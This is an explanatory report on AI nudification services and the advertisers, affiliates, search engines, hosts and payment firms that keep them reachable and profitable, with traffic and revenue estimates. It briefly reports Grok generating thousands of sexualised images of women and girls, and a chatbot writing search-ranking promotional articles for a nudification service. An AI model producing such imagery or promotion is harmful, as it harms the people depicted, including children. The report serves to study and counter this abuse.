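# The companies that keep AI nudification services profitable and reachable, and what happens when they withdraw

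## What is a nudification service, and which companies stand between it and its users?

A nudification service is a website, phone app or chat bot that uses artificial intelligence to make nude or sexual images or videos from a photo of a real person. The customer uploads an ordinary picture, perhaps from a social media profile or a school yearbook, and gets back a fake nude of the person in it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the general term for nude or sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Researchers call it "synthetic NCII" when AI made or altered the picture.

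Nudification services need other companies to send them visitors, process their payments and keep their sites online. Many of those companies are well known, and their own rules forbid this use of their products. Regulators, prosecutors and campaigners have therefore begun to press these suppliers as well as the services, reasoning that a service will shrink if people cannot find it or pay for it.

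### What the services sell

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites in July 2024 and recorded what each advertised. For ethical reasons, the researchers uploaded no photos, so their inventory covers only what was advertised, which may be more than the sites delivered.

Eighteen of the 20 sites advertised undressing in the strict sense, in which a model replaces the clothes in a photo with a generated image of what the body underneath might look like. Nine could put the person into a sexual scene, and five could change the clothes to something like lingerie or a bikini. One site pasted the person's face onto someone else's naked body. Another charged $20 an image for human "experts" to run the software, while the automated sites charged an average of 31 cents an image on their lowest paid tier.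 By mid-2025, more and more services could also turn a single photo into a short explicit video, according to *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users via Apple, Google, Meta*, an article from Indicator, a news site that covers online deception.

Of the 20 sites, 19 specialised in undressing women. Ten sites said in their terms of service that the person in the photo must consent, and seven of those also said so somewhere customers were more likely to see it, but none checked whether the person had consented.

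The form of a service determines whose permission its operator needs. A website needs a domain name and a server. A phone app usually needs a place in Apple's or Google's store. A chatbot runs inside a messaging service such as Telegram, and the company that owns the messaging service can remove it. The customer sends the bot a photo, and the bot replies with the altered version.

It is not always clear which tools count as nudification services. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, includes face-swap tools, photo editors and clothes changers if they would sexualise an uploaded photo of a real person. It leaves out AI companions and most AI pornography generators, which mainly invent fictional people. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced thousands of sexualised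 images of women and girls in December 2025. But Grok has one identifiable owner, which restricted the feature within weeks, and it never depended on obscure payment routes or paid recruiters. Pressure on suppliers is mostly a way to deal with operators who are harder to reach.

Sites that only host finished images are a separate business from nudification services. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 200 dedicated generation tools and over 50 dedicated "deepfake pornography" sites. A hosting site depends on its archive and audience, while a nudification service delivers the image to one customer, who may post it, send it to a classmate or keep it. Laws that require platforms to remove reported images, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, therefore help only after the image exists and someone has found it.

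### The harm

Victims, including children, suffer psychological and reputational damage. Some face extortion or harassment by whoever made the picture, and many withdraw from online life for fear of further abuse. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had seen their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, up to one child in 25 in some countries. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled the national rates up to the population. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), an annual study by the child-protection non-profit Thorn, found rates of a similar order of magnitude in a US survey from late 2025. Four percent of teenagers said someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and 2 percent said they had made some of someone else.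 Thorn drew its respondents from an opt-in panel and thinks under-reporting is likely. Both surveys count deepfakes made with any tool, so neither gives the share that came from nudification services.

### From DeepNude to an industry

The first widely known nudification tool was DeepNude, a 2019 program. It had over 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). It worked only on women, because its training images showed only women. DeepNude shut down under public pressure, and its code then appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported Telegram bots that did the same thing inside a chat, so customers didn't have to install anything.

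By 2023, nudification had become a business with marketing and customer service. *A Revealing Picture*, Lakatos's report for the online intelligence company Graphika, described a shift from custom work on niche forums to automated services that anyone could use within minutes. Graphika identified 34 providers whose websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos attributed the growth mainly to freely available image generators, which let many more operators produce realistic fakes cheaply. Customers used the services because they didn't have to run a model themselves. The providers advertised on social media, hired influencers, paid users for referrals and took PayPal. The market has grown since then, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 sites in March 2026.

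### From first hearing of a service to receiving an image

An intermediary is a company that supplies a service with visitors, payment, hosting or something else it needs, without running the service. To see how many there are, suppose a man wants a fake nude of a colleague and has her holiday photo, a phone and no technical skill.

A user may first hear of a service through an advertising platform, a company that sells advertising space, as Meta does on Facebook and Instagram. Meta bans advertisements for these services, so the advertisers hint at what they offer. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Graphika's 2026 follow-up, Patane found advertisements that promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos beside pictures with emojis or black boxes over them. Some of the sites behind these advertisements contained code for cloaking, which means showing reviewers a harmless version of an advertisement,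 app or page and other users the real one.

A user may also find a service through an affiliate, an outsider who earns a commission for each paying customer they send. Eight of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed a rate paid 25 to 50 percent of the revenue from new customers. Five sites also gave ordinary users two or three free images for each person they recruited. Rewards like these probably account for much of the spam under social media posts. Lakatos counted over 32,100 posts and comments with referral links on Reddit and X in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 1,280 in all of 2022. In late 2025, one service gave itself the right to cancel rewards and delete users' credits. Its mentions in the Reddit communities covered by *It Takes a Forum* (2026) then dwindled, and most of the later ones were complaints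 about lost credits. The timing is consistent with the new terms causing the decline, but does not prove it.

A user who knows only that such services exist turns to a search engine. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general complained to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo that their search engines sent people straight to the services and to articles ranking the best ones. Content farms, sites that publish cheap articles in bulk to rank in search results and earn money from the links, can profit from these rankings. A user who prefers an app goes to an app store, whose owner decides which apps to list and can remove them later.

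A nudification website relies on companies its users will probably never notice. A registrar sold the operator the domain name and can suspend it. A host runs the computers that store the site. Between the host and the visitor there is often a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers speed up delivery, absorb attacks and hide the original host. This matters for enforcement because anyone trying to find the original host will reach the CDN first.

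Next he needs an account, though four of the 20 sites let people start generating images without one. Twelve accepted a Google login, and smaller numbers accepted Discord, Apple or Twitter. With these sign-in providers he doesn't have to create a password, and a familiar logo may also reassure him.

Eight sites gave users their first nude image for free, with enough blur or watermarking to make them want the clean copy. To buy it, users need a payment processor, the company that moves their money to the site's operator. Card payments also need an acquirer, the bank or processor that accepts them on behalf of a merchant. Eight of the sites took PayPal, seven took cards, and 17 took cryptocurrency, typically through gateway firms that make it manageable for beginners.

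The operator of a nudification site may not have built the AI model that generates the images. Many operators start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision. Others rent access to another operator's system. Five of the 20 sites sold such access, for $20 to $299, so that buyers could open a site under another name. The man with the holiday photo cannot tell which kind of site he is using, and he has his image a few minutes after his first visit.

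### Which suppliers are chokepoints

A chokepoint is an input that few companies supply and that is slow or expensive to replace, so losing it hurts many services at once. Gibson and colleagues took the idea from research on email spam, in which Levchenko and colleagues traced a spam network's profits to three banks. Pressure on a supplier does little good unless its input is a chokepoint and the supplier is willing to act or a court or regulator can compel it to.

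Most of the inputs in the customer's path fail at least one of these conditions. Google's login is concentrated and Google could withdraw it, but the operator can ask for an email address instead, which delays the customer by perhaps a minute. CDNs are also concentrated, and about 58 percent of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed used Cloudflare. But the Institute also found that most operators used modern web tools that let them set up again elsewhere quickly, and it concluded that one-off takedown requests would probably not be enough without coordination between providers. The maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once people have copied the files.

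There are few card networks, and cryptocurrency is an awkward substitute for someone making an impulse purchase. Yet five of the 20 sites in 2024 already accepted only cryptocurrency, so a service can evidently operate without card payments. Four sites gave discounts of 10 to 20 percent to customers who paid in cryptocurrency. Perhaps customers dislike using it and need an incentive, or perhaps card fees and frozen accounts cost operators more than the discount.

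A supplier also has to know whom it is serving before it can refuse. Cloaking deceives advertising reviewers, and transaction laundering similarly deceives payment processors by passing card payments for a banned business through a merchant account opened for a different one. A processor that sincerely enforces a strict policy can therefore still be paying out to a nudification service.

When a supplier withdraws, the usual worry is displacement, the movement of users or operators to a substitute after one service, supplier or route is cut off. DeepNude's reappearance on GitHub is an early example. The favourite counterexample is MrDeepFakes, the best-known host of deepfake pornography, which shut in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service. Its operators said that data loss made it impossible to go on. Ding and colleagues argue that cutting off a supplier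 would work about as well on nudification services. That seems doubtful, because a nudification service can put the same model behind a new domain name, so it has much less to lose than MrDeepFakes, which lost an archive and a community that had taken years to build.

### Four outcomes that do not move together

Studies of these interventions measure four different outcomes: whether a site is offline, whether fewer people visit, whether revenue falls and whether fewer people come to harm. Much of the disagreement about what works comes from treating evidence of one outcome as evidence of another.

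Closing one nudification site may do little more than move its users to another address, because operators keep spare domains. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 high-traffic sites and found at least 12 clusters of domains that appeared to share an operator. Ten leading sites together drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, even though several services had shut by late 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

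Visits and revenue can also change independently. A service that loses card payments may keep all its visitors, who still use the free samples, but fewer of them buy. Removing advertisements could drive away people who are only curious while paying regulars stay. Estimates of web traffic also miss anyone who has moved to a chat bot, so a measured fall in visits may partly reflect users switching to bots.

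The weakest connection is between revenue and harm. A thousand images cost $310 at the average price in 2024, and $60 at the cheapest site, so one customer can harm many people for little money. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home instead of paying for a service generates no revenue and may do just as much damage. Some revenue also comes from customers who receive no images. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes advertisements for services that apparently never deliver the promised nudes. Shutting down a fraud like that would reduce the industry's revenue but not the number of people victimized by its images.

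Harm is also the hardest of the four to measure. Surveys are infrequent, and many victims never learn that a picture exists. Thorn reported 4 percent for 2025 and 6 percent for 2024, but the figures come from different studies, and the gap is too small to treat as a decline. Nobody can yet trace the effects of an intervention through the whole supply chain either. In April 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned content based on the likeness of real people. Ding and colleagues reasoned that the ban should lead to fewer such models and then perhaps fewer nudification apps, but they knew of no shared database that would show whether it had.

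## How large is the market, where do its visits come from, and what does it earn?

Operators of nudification services do not publish their visitor numbers or sales, so researchers estimate the market's size by listing sites and adding up estimates of each site's traffic. The monthly totals since 2023 range from about 10 million to over 50 million. Much of that spread comes from differences in which sites researchers listed and what unit they counted, so it is poor evidence of growth.

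### How many people visit

Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, described Graphika's 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 as 24 million people, but the number of people was probably lower. A site's unique visitors are the different devices that open it within a month, so a man who compares five services can add five to the total.

In July 2025 Lakatos, this time writing for Indicator, reviewed 85 sites by hand and gathered data on them from outside providers. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The online magazine Thred reported that number as a six-month total, which is hard to believe because Indicator's later figures show that ten leading sites alone drew close to 10 million visits in one month that spring.

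The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched more widely in March 2026. It ran queries on Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed the links it found, and collected more links from social media posts. It then checked by hand that each site could sexualise an uploaded photo. Together, the resulting 181 sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. One site had over 9 million, more than a fifth of the total. The true audience was somewhat larger, because 21 of the sites had no traffic data.

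The leading nudification sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the European Union, according to the most recent count, in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

| Count | Sites | Period | Unit | Monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 34 | September 2023 | Unique visitors | Over 24 million |
| Lakatos | 85 | Six months to May 2025 | Visitors | 18.5 million |
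| Indicator | 10 | October 2025 | Visits | Over 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | Unique visitors | 40.1 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Top 10 of the 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits | About 54 million |
| Mantzarlis | About 10 | October 2026 | Visits | Over 38 million |

The two October figures may not reliably show how much traffic grew, even though they come from the same publication and cover about the same number of sites. They suggest that traffic almost quadrupled in a year. But the Institute's top ten had about 54 million visits a month between those dates, so the three figures together would mean that traffic quintupled within a few months and then fell by almost a third.

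Some of that jump may be real, since the Grok scandal widely publicized the idea of undressing photos in January 2026, but differences between the two lists probably explain more of it. The Institute's largest site had nearly as many unique visitors in an average month as Indicator's ten sites together had visits in October 2025, so either that site grew enormously over the winter or Indicator's list did not include it. The Institute's list also includes general photo editors, and traffic estimates include all their visitors, many of whom presumably aren't there to undress photos.

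The estimates are also rough. The Institute and Mantzarlis both used SimilarWeb, which models a site's traffic from the browsing it can observe, without seeing the operator's records. The Institute advises treating the results as a guide to scale and proportion. It is even more cautious about national figures, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a visitor in London appear to be in another country. Estimates for a single domain can also mislead in this market, because when an operator moves to a spare address, the old site seems to collapse and a new one to boom.

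Measuring a trend requires counting visits to the same sites in the same way over time. The closest evidence is Indicator's finding that traffic to the ten sites it tracked rose 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. Over roughly the same period, visits to the main domain of Clothoff, a service often named in the press, more than doubled to 1.98 million. If Clothoff was one of the ten, the other nine together probably lost visitors, which would fit with users moving between services more than with new users arriving. At most, these counts show that the sites draw tens of millions of visits a month and that the audience had not shrunk by late 2026.

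### Where the visits come from

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also used SimilarWeb to break down the 161 million visits to the top ten sites it studied between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Source | Visits over three months | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5 |
| Organic search (unpaid results) | 40.3 million | 25.0 |
| Referrals (links on other websites) | 25.97 million | 16.1 |
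| Social media | 5.79 million | 3.6 |
| Display advertising | 4.39 million | 2.7 |
| Email | 10,396 | Under 0.01 |
| Paid search | 1,406 | Under 0.001 |

Advertising and social media together account for about one visit in 16 to these sites, while search accounts for one in four. These shares may understate the importance of advertising and social media, because the table records only the last step before each visit, and its largest row is the least informative.

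The analytics company counts a visit as direct when it can find no preceding page. The visitor may have typed the address, used a bookmark or tapped a link in a private message that didn't pass on its source. The direct label therefore doesn't show how the visitor first heard of the site. Suppose a man clicks on an advertisement on Monday, bookmarks the site and uses the bookmark to return five times that week. The company would count one visit from display advertising and five direct visits, although he might never have come without the advertisement.

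Referral counts probably understate the visits that TikTok prompts. The Institute found numerous videos there promoting nudification tools, some from people who said they received free credits for each video. But TikTok accounted for only 3,812 visits to the ten sites in three months, compared with 1.82 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X. The videos may have persuaded almost nobody, or viewers may have remembered a tool's name and typed it into a browser, in which case their visits appear as direct or search traffic.

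The other rows have similar problems. The organic search figure overstates how many people discover a service by searching, because it includes people who already know the service and type its name into Google. It also leaves out people who search for undressing tools, open an article ranking them and click on a link there, because those visits count as referrals.

Visits from advertising are hard to separate too. Patane found Facebook advertisements that led to the service through an intermediary page, and such a visit could count as a referral. SimilarWeb may also class some clicks on paid Facebook and Instagram posts as social media traffic, but this would make little difference because the two platforms together supplied about 855,000 visits, or half a percent of the total.

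The table is therefore a reasonable guide to the visits a site would lose in the first days after a source disappeared. It understates the loss over the following year, because a site that lost its advertisements or search listings would also lose the returning visitors they would have brought in.

### What customers pay

Most visits bring in no money, partly because operators give away samples. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that sites typically offered one to five free images. Mantzarlis reports a late 2026 test of ten sites using a realistic picture of a nonexistent person. Eight began undressing the picture without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. That is a larger share than the eight in 20 that Gibson and colleagues found in 2024, but the samples are too small and too different to prove that sites now give away more.

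After the samples, customers buy credits or a subscription. The Institute found prices of 10 to 50 cents an image, bundles of credits from $9.99, and subscriptions of $9.99 to $19.99 a month. Telegram bots generally charged from about $1 for an image or video. Patane found sites that priced images in "gems" or "desires", which customers had to buy first. These currencies make it harder to see what one image costs, and leftover credits give customers a reason to return.

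Gibson and colleagues sorted the 2024 subscriptions into three designs. Eight sites reserved features for the more expensive plans, sometimes including watermark removal or the ability to undress someone at all. Seven offered much the same features on every plan, but their higher plans included more images and larger discounts on extra credits. Four sold a single plan, at an average of $16 a month. The average cost of an image was similar across the designs, at 30 to 35 cents. Operators seem to compete more on how they package the images than on price, and the extras they sell include faster processing and priority in the queue.

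These prices limit what an operator can earn from one customer. A man who wants one picture of one colleague may need only the smallest bundle. To earn more from him, the operator has to sell him a subscription or another product, such as video.

### How Indicator reached $36 million a year

Lakatos and Indicator published what they believed was the first estimate of the sites' total revenue. AFP's *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail* (2025) reported it as up to $36 million a year for the 85 sites, but the underlying calculation covers far fewer than 85.

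Indicator estimated that 18 of the 85 sites together made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May 2025. Doubling those figures gives $5.2 million to $36.8 million a year, and the upper end matches the published maximum. The annual estimate is better stated as this full range, and it includes nothing for the other 67 sites.

The weakest step in the revenue estimate is almost certainly the one from visits to sales. Outsiders can estimate a site's traffic and read its prices, but only the operator and its payment companies know how many visitors buy and how much they spend. A small change in the assumed share of buyers changes the estimate a lot. If all 18.5 million monthly visitors had gone to these 18 sites and each buyer had spent $15, the upper end would require about one purchase for every 90 visitors, and the lower end about one for every 640. Neither rate is implausible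 for a website that offers free samples.

Doubling a half-year total also assumes that the next six months will resemble the last six. That is risky for any one site, because sites close and reopen under other names, but safer for all 18 together.

Other gaps lower the estimate. According to Thred, it leaves out Telegram, where many bots take payment inside the app. It also leaves out phone apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) put the revenue of 135 of those at $3.9 billion, apparently including whatever else the apps sold. So $36 million is the top of a range for some websites in early 2025, and the whole market may well earn more.

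One prominent service said its affiliates had earned $2.6 million, a claim Patane could not verify. If it is true and the service always paid a 40 percent commission, those affiliates brought in $6.5 million of sales. That sum cannot be compared with Indicator's range without knowing how many years it covers.

### What losing a supplier would cost one site

As an example for comparing the suppliers, suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits a month, 1 percent of them end in a purchase, and the average purchase is $15. The operator then makes 10,000 sales and takes in $150,000 a month. That is within Indicator's range, which averages roughly $24,000 to $170,000 a month for each of the 18 sites. The $15 is in line with the subscription prices above, but the 1 percent is a guess.

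Suppose also that the site gets its visits from the same sources as the top ten, that visitors from every source are equally likely to buy, and that visitors from a lost source do not return by another route.

| Event or expense | Calculation | Monthly cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Display advertising stops | 2.7% of $150,000 | $4,050 |
| Organic search stops | 25% of $150,000 | $37,500 |
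| Card payments stop, and half the buyers will not pay another way | 50% of $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Affiliates take 40% of referred sales | 40% of 16.1% of $150,000 | $9,660 |

The suppliers stay in the same order if the overall share of visits that end in a purchase changes. If that share is only 0.2 percent, the operator takes in $30,000 and every cost in the table falls to a fifth, but cards are still worth twice as much as search and over 18 times as much as display advertising. Uncertainty about this share makes Indicator's range so wide, but it matters much less when deciding which supplier to press.

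Differences between visitors matter more. People who search for an undressing tool presumably want one, while people who click on an advertisement may only be curious. If 2 percent of search visits lead to a purchase, search is worth $75,000 a month, the same as the table's figure for cards. If 0.2 percent of advertising visits lead to a purchase, advertising is worth $810.

Advertising could be worth even more, because some direct visitors may have first found the site through an advertisement. If they account for one in ten direct visits, those 52,500 visits are worth another $7,875, and losing advertisements would eventually cost the operator $11,925, almost three times the figure in the table. Most of that loss would be delayed, because existing customers would keep coming back until they lost interest.

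Other routes to the site and other payment methods reduce these losses. If 60 percent of the people who would have used a search engine find the site another way, losing search costs $15,000 instead of $37,500. Losing cards also costs $15,000 if one buyer in ten refuses to pay by another method. With the other assumptions unchanged, losing cards costs more than losing search only if over a quarter of buyers would not buy without them.

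Losing affiliates costs an operator less than their share of sales suggests, because it no longer pays them commission. If every referral visit came from an affiliate and all the affiliates withdrew, the operator would lose $24,150 in sales but save $9,660 in commission, a net loss of $14,490. When several suppliers withdraw, the combined loss can be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. A site that loses search keeps three-quarters of its sales, and if it also loses cards, it keeps half of those, or $56,250. Its loss is $93,750 rather than the $112,500 total of the two rows, because some of the buyers who would have refused to pay another way never reached the site.

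These sums are all revenue, and an operator will stay in business only if enough is left after expenses. Suppose the site costs $90,000 a month to run, including commission, and these costs stay the same when sales fall. It then makes a monthly profit of $60,000. Without organic search, the profit falls to $22,500 and the site survives, but without card payments it loses $15,000 a month. An operator who pays for computing power per image would spend less as sales fell and could hold out longer.

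## How do search engines, promotional articles and paid referrers bring in users?

Unpaid search results and links on other websites together supply about two-fifths of the visits to the leading nudification sites. The two often work in combination. Someone who searches for an undressing tool may find an article that ranks the best ones and follow a link from it, and the article's publisher may earn a share of what that person spends.

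### How a "best apps" article makes money

Content farms publish articles that match phrases people already type into search engines. A match alone rarely gets a page near the top of the results, because search engines also favour sites with authority, which they judge by the number and quality of the sites that link to them. A new site has no authority, so publishers place their articles on sites that already have it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found promotional articles in niche outlets about technology or pornography, but also on unrelated sites, including one about crochet. The owner of an unrelated site may sell space to anyone, or may have lost control of the site.

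Some promoters use other organizations' websites without permission. Between August and October 2025, Patane found Google results for PDFs that spammers had planted on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School and state agencies in California and New York. The PDFs repeated popular search terms and had "try" buttons that led to nudification services and other AI pornography sites. Spammers already used this technique to promote other kinds of sites. The Business Standard's *Deepfake clickbait tops Google search results for harassment victims* describes similar pages aimed at people searching for a victim's name, most of which sent visitors to pornography or betting sites.

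An affiliate's link contains a code that identifies the affiliate. When a visitor arrives, the nudification site can store the code in his browser, and if he later pays, the site credits the affiliate with a share of the sale. Suppose again that one visit in 100 ends in a $15 purchase. At a 40 percent commission, an article that sends the site 1,000 visitors a month earns its publisher $60 a month.

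That pay is low for a writer, but a chatbot can produce the article almost for free. Patane found 54 public chats on the AI platform Blackbox that promoted a nudification service or other AI pornography sites. The prompts asked for articles that were "ready to rank on Google", and some of the chats were created in batches within about ten minutes. Search engines then listed the chats themselves, so the promoter didn't need a website. Twenty-two of the chats promoted the same nudification service. Some prompts asked for articles about "teen safety" or the service's legality, but the articles still linked to the service.

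These articles also help users find a replacement when a service closes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that lists of Telegram bots often rank highly and that their publishers update them as Telegram removes bots. A publisher therefore needs only a small edit to give readers a working link after a bot is removed.

Publicity probably helps the publishers too. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), an earlier study for the Institute, reports that Google searches for one app and others like it jumped after the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on that app in August 2021. People who had just learned from the news that such tools existed would have been ideal readers for an article ranking them.

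### How operators pay their affiliates

The service that says it has paid affiliates $2.6 million pays commissions of up to 40 percent every week, in a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. Sites in this business often disappear, and weekly payment limits how much an affiliate can lose if this one does.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it examined, or 7 percent. Gibson and colleagues had found affiliate programmes on eight of 20 sites. The difference probably reflects the teams' methods more than any decline. The Institute ran an automated scan of sitemaps, which list a website's pages for search engines, and noticed several more programmes in footers and policy pages. Gibson and colleagues also chose popular sites, which may be more likely to recruit affiliates.

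At least one programme tracked its referrals with software marketed to legitimate online shops. If the software's maker closed the account, the operator might lose track of which affiliates it owed money. But the software's job is simple enough that an operator who can run a nudification site can probably write a basic replacement or switch to a competing product, so affiliate software is unlikely to be a chokepoint. Programmes may be more vulnerable to affiliates losing trust that they will be paid, since Reddit mentions of one service dwindled after it gave itself the right to cancel rewards.

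Affiliates suit the operator because they cost nothing until someone buys. They also do the spamming, so the platforms ban their accounts instead of the operator's. At least some operators know about it. Lakatos saw administrators of several services teaching users how to make comments with referral links more visible.

### Promotion on YouTube and X

YouTube sends the leading sites nearly a third of their visits from social media, more than any other social platform. Fortune (2023) reported that one undressing app had paid for sponsored content on YouTube. In February and March 2026, Patane found 25 channels with videos that offered discount codes for undressing tools or explained how to install modified apps. The discount videos sent viewers to coupon websites, where clicking an offer often opened the nudification service. Patane could not establish whether the people behind the channels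 worked with the services.

X has more promotion than YouTube but sends fewer visits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected almost ten times as many posts from X as from YouTube in its keyword searches, yet YouTube sent the top ten sites 40 percent more visits. The comparison is loose because the posts from X include ordinary discussion and requests to Grok, but it fits other evidence that people ignore most of the spam on X.

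Much of that spam comes from automated accounts. The Institute counted 3,674 accounts that together posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026. Many used identical wording, and some of the posts appeared under pictures of a visibly underage girl. Patane traced a larger network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, which used 16 post templates to promote one prominent service more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026. Both sets of posts called the tool "insane", so the two counts may describe the same campaign and include some of the same accounts.

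In both counts, the average account posted less than twice. Suspending one account therefore removes very few posts, and X would have to recognise the templates or block the links to make much difference.

It is doubtful that the network brought in many customers. Patane examined its ten busiest accounts over one week and found that they had few or no followers and that hardly anyone responded to their posts. In the Institute's data, promotional posts with video drew an average of 891 reactions, compared with 21 for text alone, and the most successful post drew over 33,500. A few popular videos may account for more of the 1.3 million visits from X than tens of thousands of spam posts.

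Spam posts that get no reactions can still bring in users if people find them by searching X. Puglielli and Craanen found that promoters tagged posts with the names of well-known tools that had closed, which would reach former customers searching for those tools. In the same study, they counted 410,592 mentions of 31 tools across several platforms between June 2020 and July 2025, over 70 percent of them on X, and concluded that X was a major source of users for the tools. Mentions are weak evidence for that conclusion because they include criticism of the tools and don't show whether anyone clicked.

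### What a search returns

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 search test found links to nudification tools on the first page of results on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Articles promoting particular apps or Telegram bots were among the top results on all three. But the researchers used a single query that joined 11 alternative phrases with "OR". Few users would type that, and each added phrase made a match with a tool more likely. The Institute also gave no count for each search engine, so it is hard to tell from a later test whether the results have improved.

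Puglielli and Craanen's earlier test was closer to what a user might do. The researchers used a new account in the UK to enter three short queries into the same search engines, and looked for tools among the first 20 results. Every search led to at least one. Bing ranked a tool first for all three queries, and for one query all its results linked to tools. Google and Yahoo each ranked a tool first at least once. The researchers chose the queries partly because the words often appeared in the tools' domain names, which made matches likely. But the same words appear in news stories, and a curious reader would probably try them.

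Both tests show that finding a tool takes little skill, but their queries were too different to tell whether it became easier or harder between 2025 and 2026.

Lai (2025) counted the nudification sites on the first page of search results for three phrases that differed by only one word. She did this in November 2025 for *A year on*, a study for the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters.

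| Phrase | Google (10 results) | Bing (10 results) | Yahoo (7 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The first phrase brought up articles about the tools instead of the tools themselves. The search companies may have acted on that phrase, or news coverage may have unintentionally pushed the tools down the rankings. Either way, a user could get around the improvement by changing one word. Lai found all this with the broadband connection's parental controls switched on, so the controls would not have protected a family that relied on them.

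### What the search companies have changed

Most of the measures that search companies have announced deal with images that have already been made. Someone who appears in a fake explicit image can ask Google to delist it by submitting the addresses of the image and its page, though Google warns that the image may still exist on the web. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, announced that after a successful request Google would also remove duplicates and try to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person. Wong (2026), in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*, announced an easier request process. Microsoft also helps people remove deepfake nudes from Bing's image search, as the State Attorneys General (2025) acknowledged in their letter to the search companies.

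In 2024, Google also began lowering the search ranking of sites from which it had removed many fake explicit images. This could hurt an image site like MrDeepFakes. It hardly affects nudification services, as Indicator pointed out that August, because they don't typically host the pictures their customers make. Victims therefore have no page on the service's site to report, so the removals that would lower its ranking don't accumulate.

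Google says its 2024 changes reduced exposure to explicit image results by over 70 percent, but only for searches for fake explicit content that include a person's name. Before those changes, NBC News searched for 36 female celebrities with explicit-content filters off. DT Next reported that the top results linked to deepfakes for 34 of them on Google and 35 on Bing. Repeating that test would provide a check on Google's figure, but the later tests by the Institute, Internet Matters and the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar did not search for people by name.

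Some outside evidence suggests that demotion in search results reduced visits to image sites. Google began lowering deepfake porn sites in its rankings in spring 2024. In the first ten days of May, desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes was 21 percent below its average for the previous six months, and the second most popular site's was down 25 percent, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024). MrDeepFakes received 60 percent of its traffic from unpaid search in June 2024, according to Indicator. Bloomberg cited estimates that Google handled 80 to 90 percent of searches, so Google probably sent about half the site's visitors and was its largest source.

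If search supplied 60 percent of all visits, a 21 percent fall in search traffic would reduce total visits to MrDeepFakes by about 13 percent. But ten days is a short time, and Bloomberg could not compare MrDeepFakes with a similar site that Google had left alone.

### Has anyone measured the effect on the tools?

Digitalt Ansvar's *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent before-and-after test of search results. The researchers entered one general query for deepfake pornography in February 2024 and again in October 2025, and classified each search engine's first 100 results from their descriptions. They counted any result that appeared to offer fake sexual images or tools for making them.

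| Search engine | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 92 | 0 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 | 0 |
| Google | 26 | 33 |

Google listed more of these pages than before but ranked them much lower. Since most people look only at the first few results, Google may still have reduced exposure to them. Bing and DuckDuckGo had removed all of them from the first 100 results.

The test doesn't show how much harder the tools became to find, because it counted them together with image sites and used a query mainly for images. Lai's results suggest that Bing's improvement did not extend to the tools. In October, Bing returned none of the pages Digitalt Ansvar was looking for, but in November, eight of its ten first-page results for one of Lai's phrases were nudification sites.

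Digitalt Ansvar found that in September 2025, after the demotion, search engines still supplied between 43 and 83 percent of visits to the dedicated sites in Google's results. It did not measure whether fewer people visited the sites, so total visits may have fallen sharply.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of search changes on visits to nudification services. The ten leading services that Indicator tracked had not lost visits by October 2025, but this is weak evidence on whether delisting would work, because there is no sign that the search companies had delisted them. A useful study would repeat the same queries every week and track visits from each search engine separately. If Bing then removed the tools and Google didn't, researchers could compare visits from the two to measure how many the removal had prevented, and use any rise in visits from other sources to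 measure how many users had found another route.

### Why chatbots refuse what search engines provide

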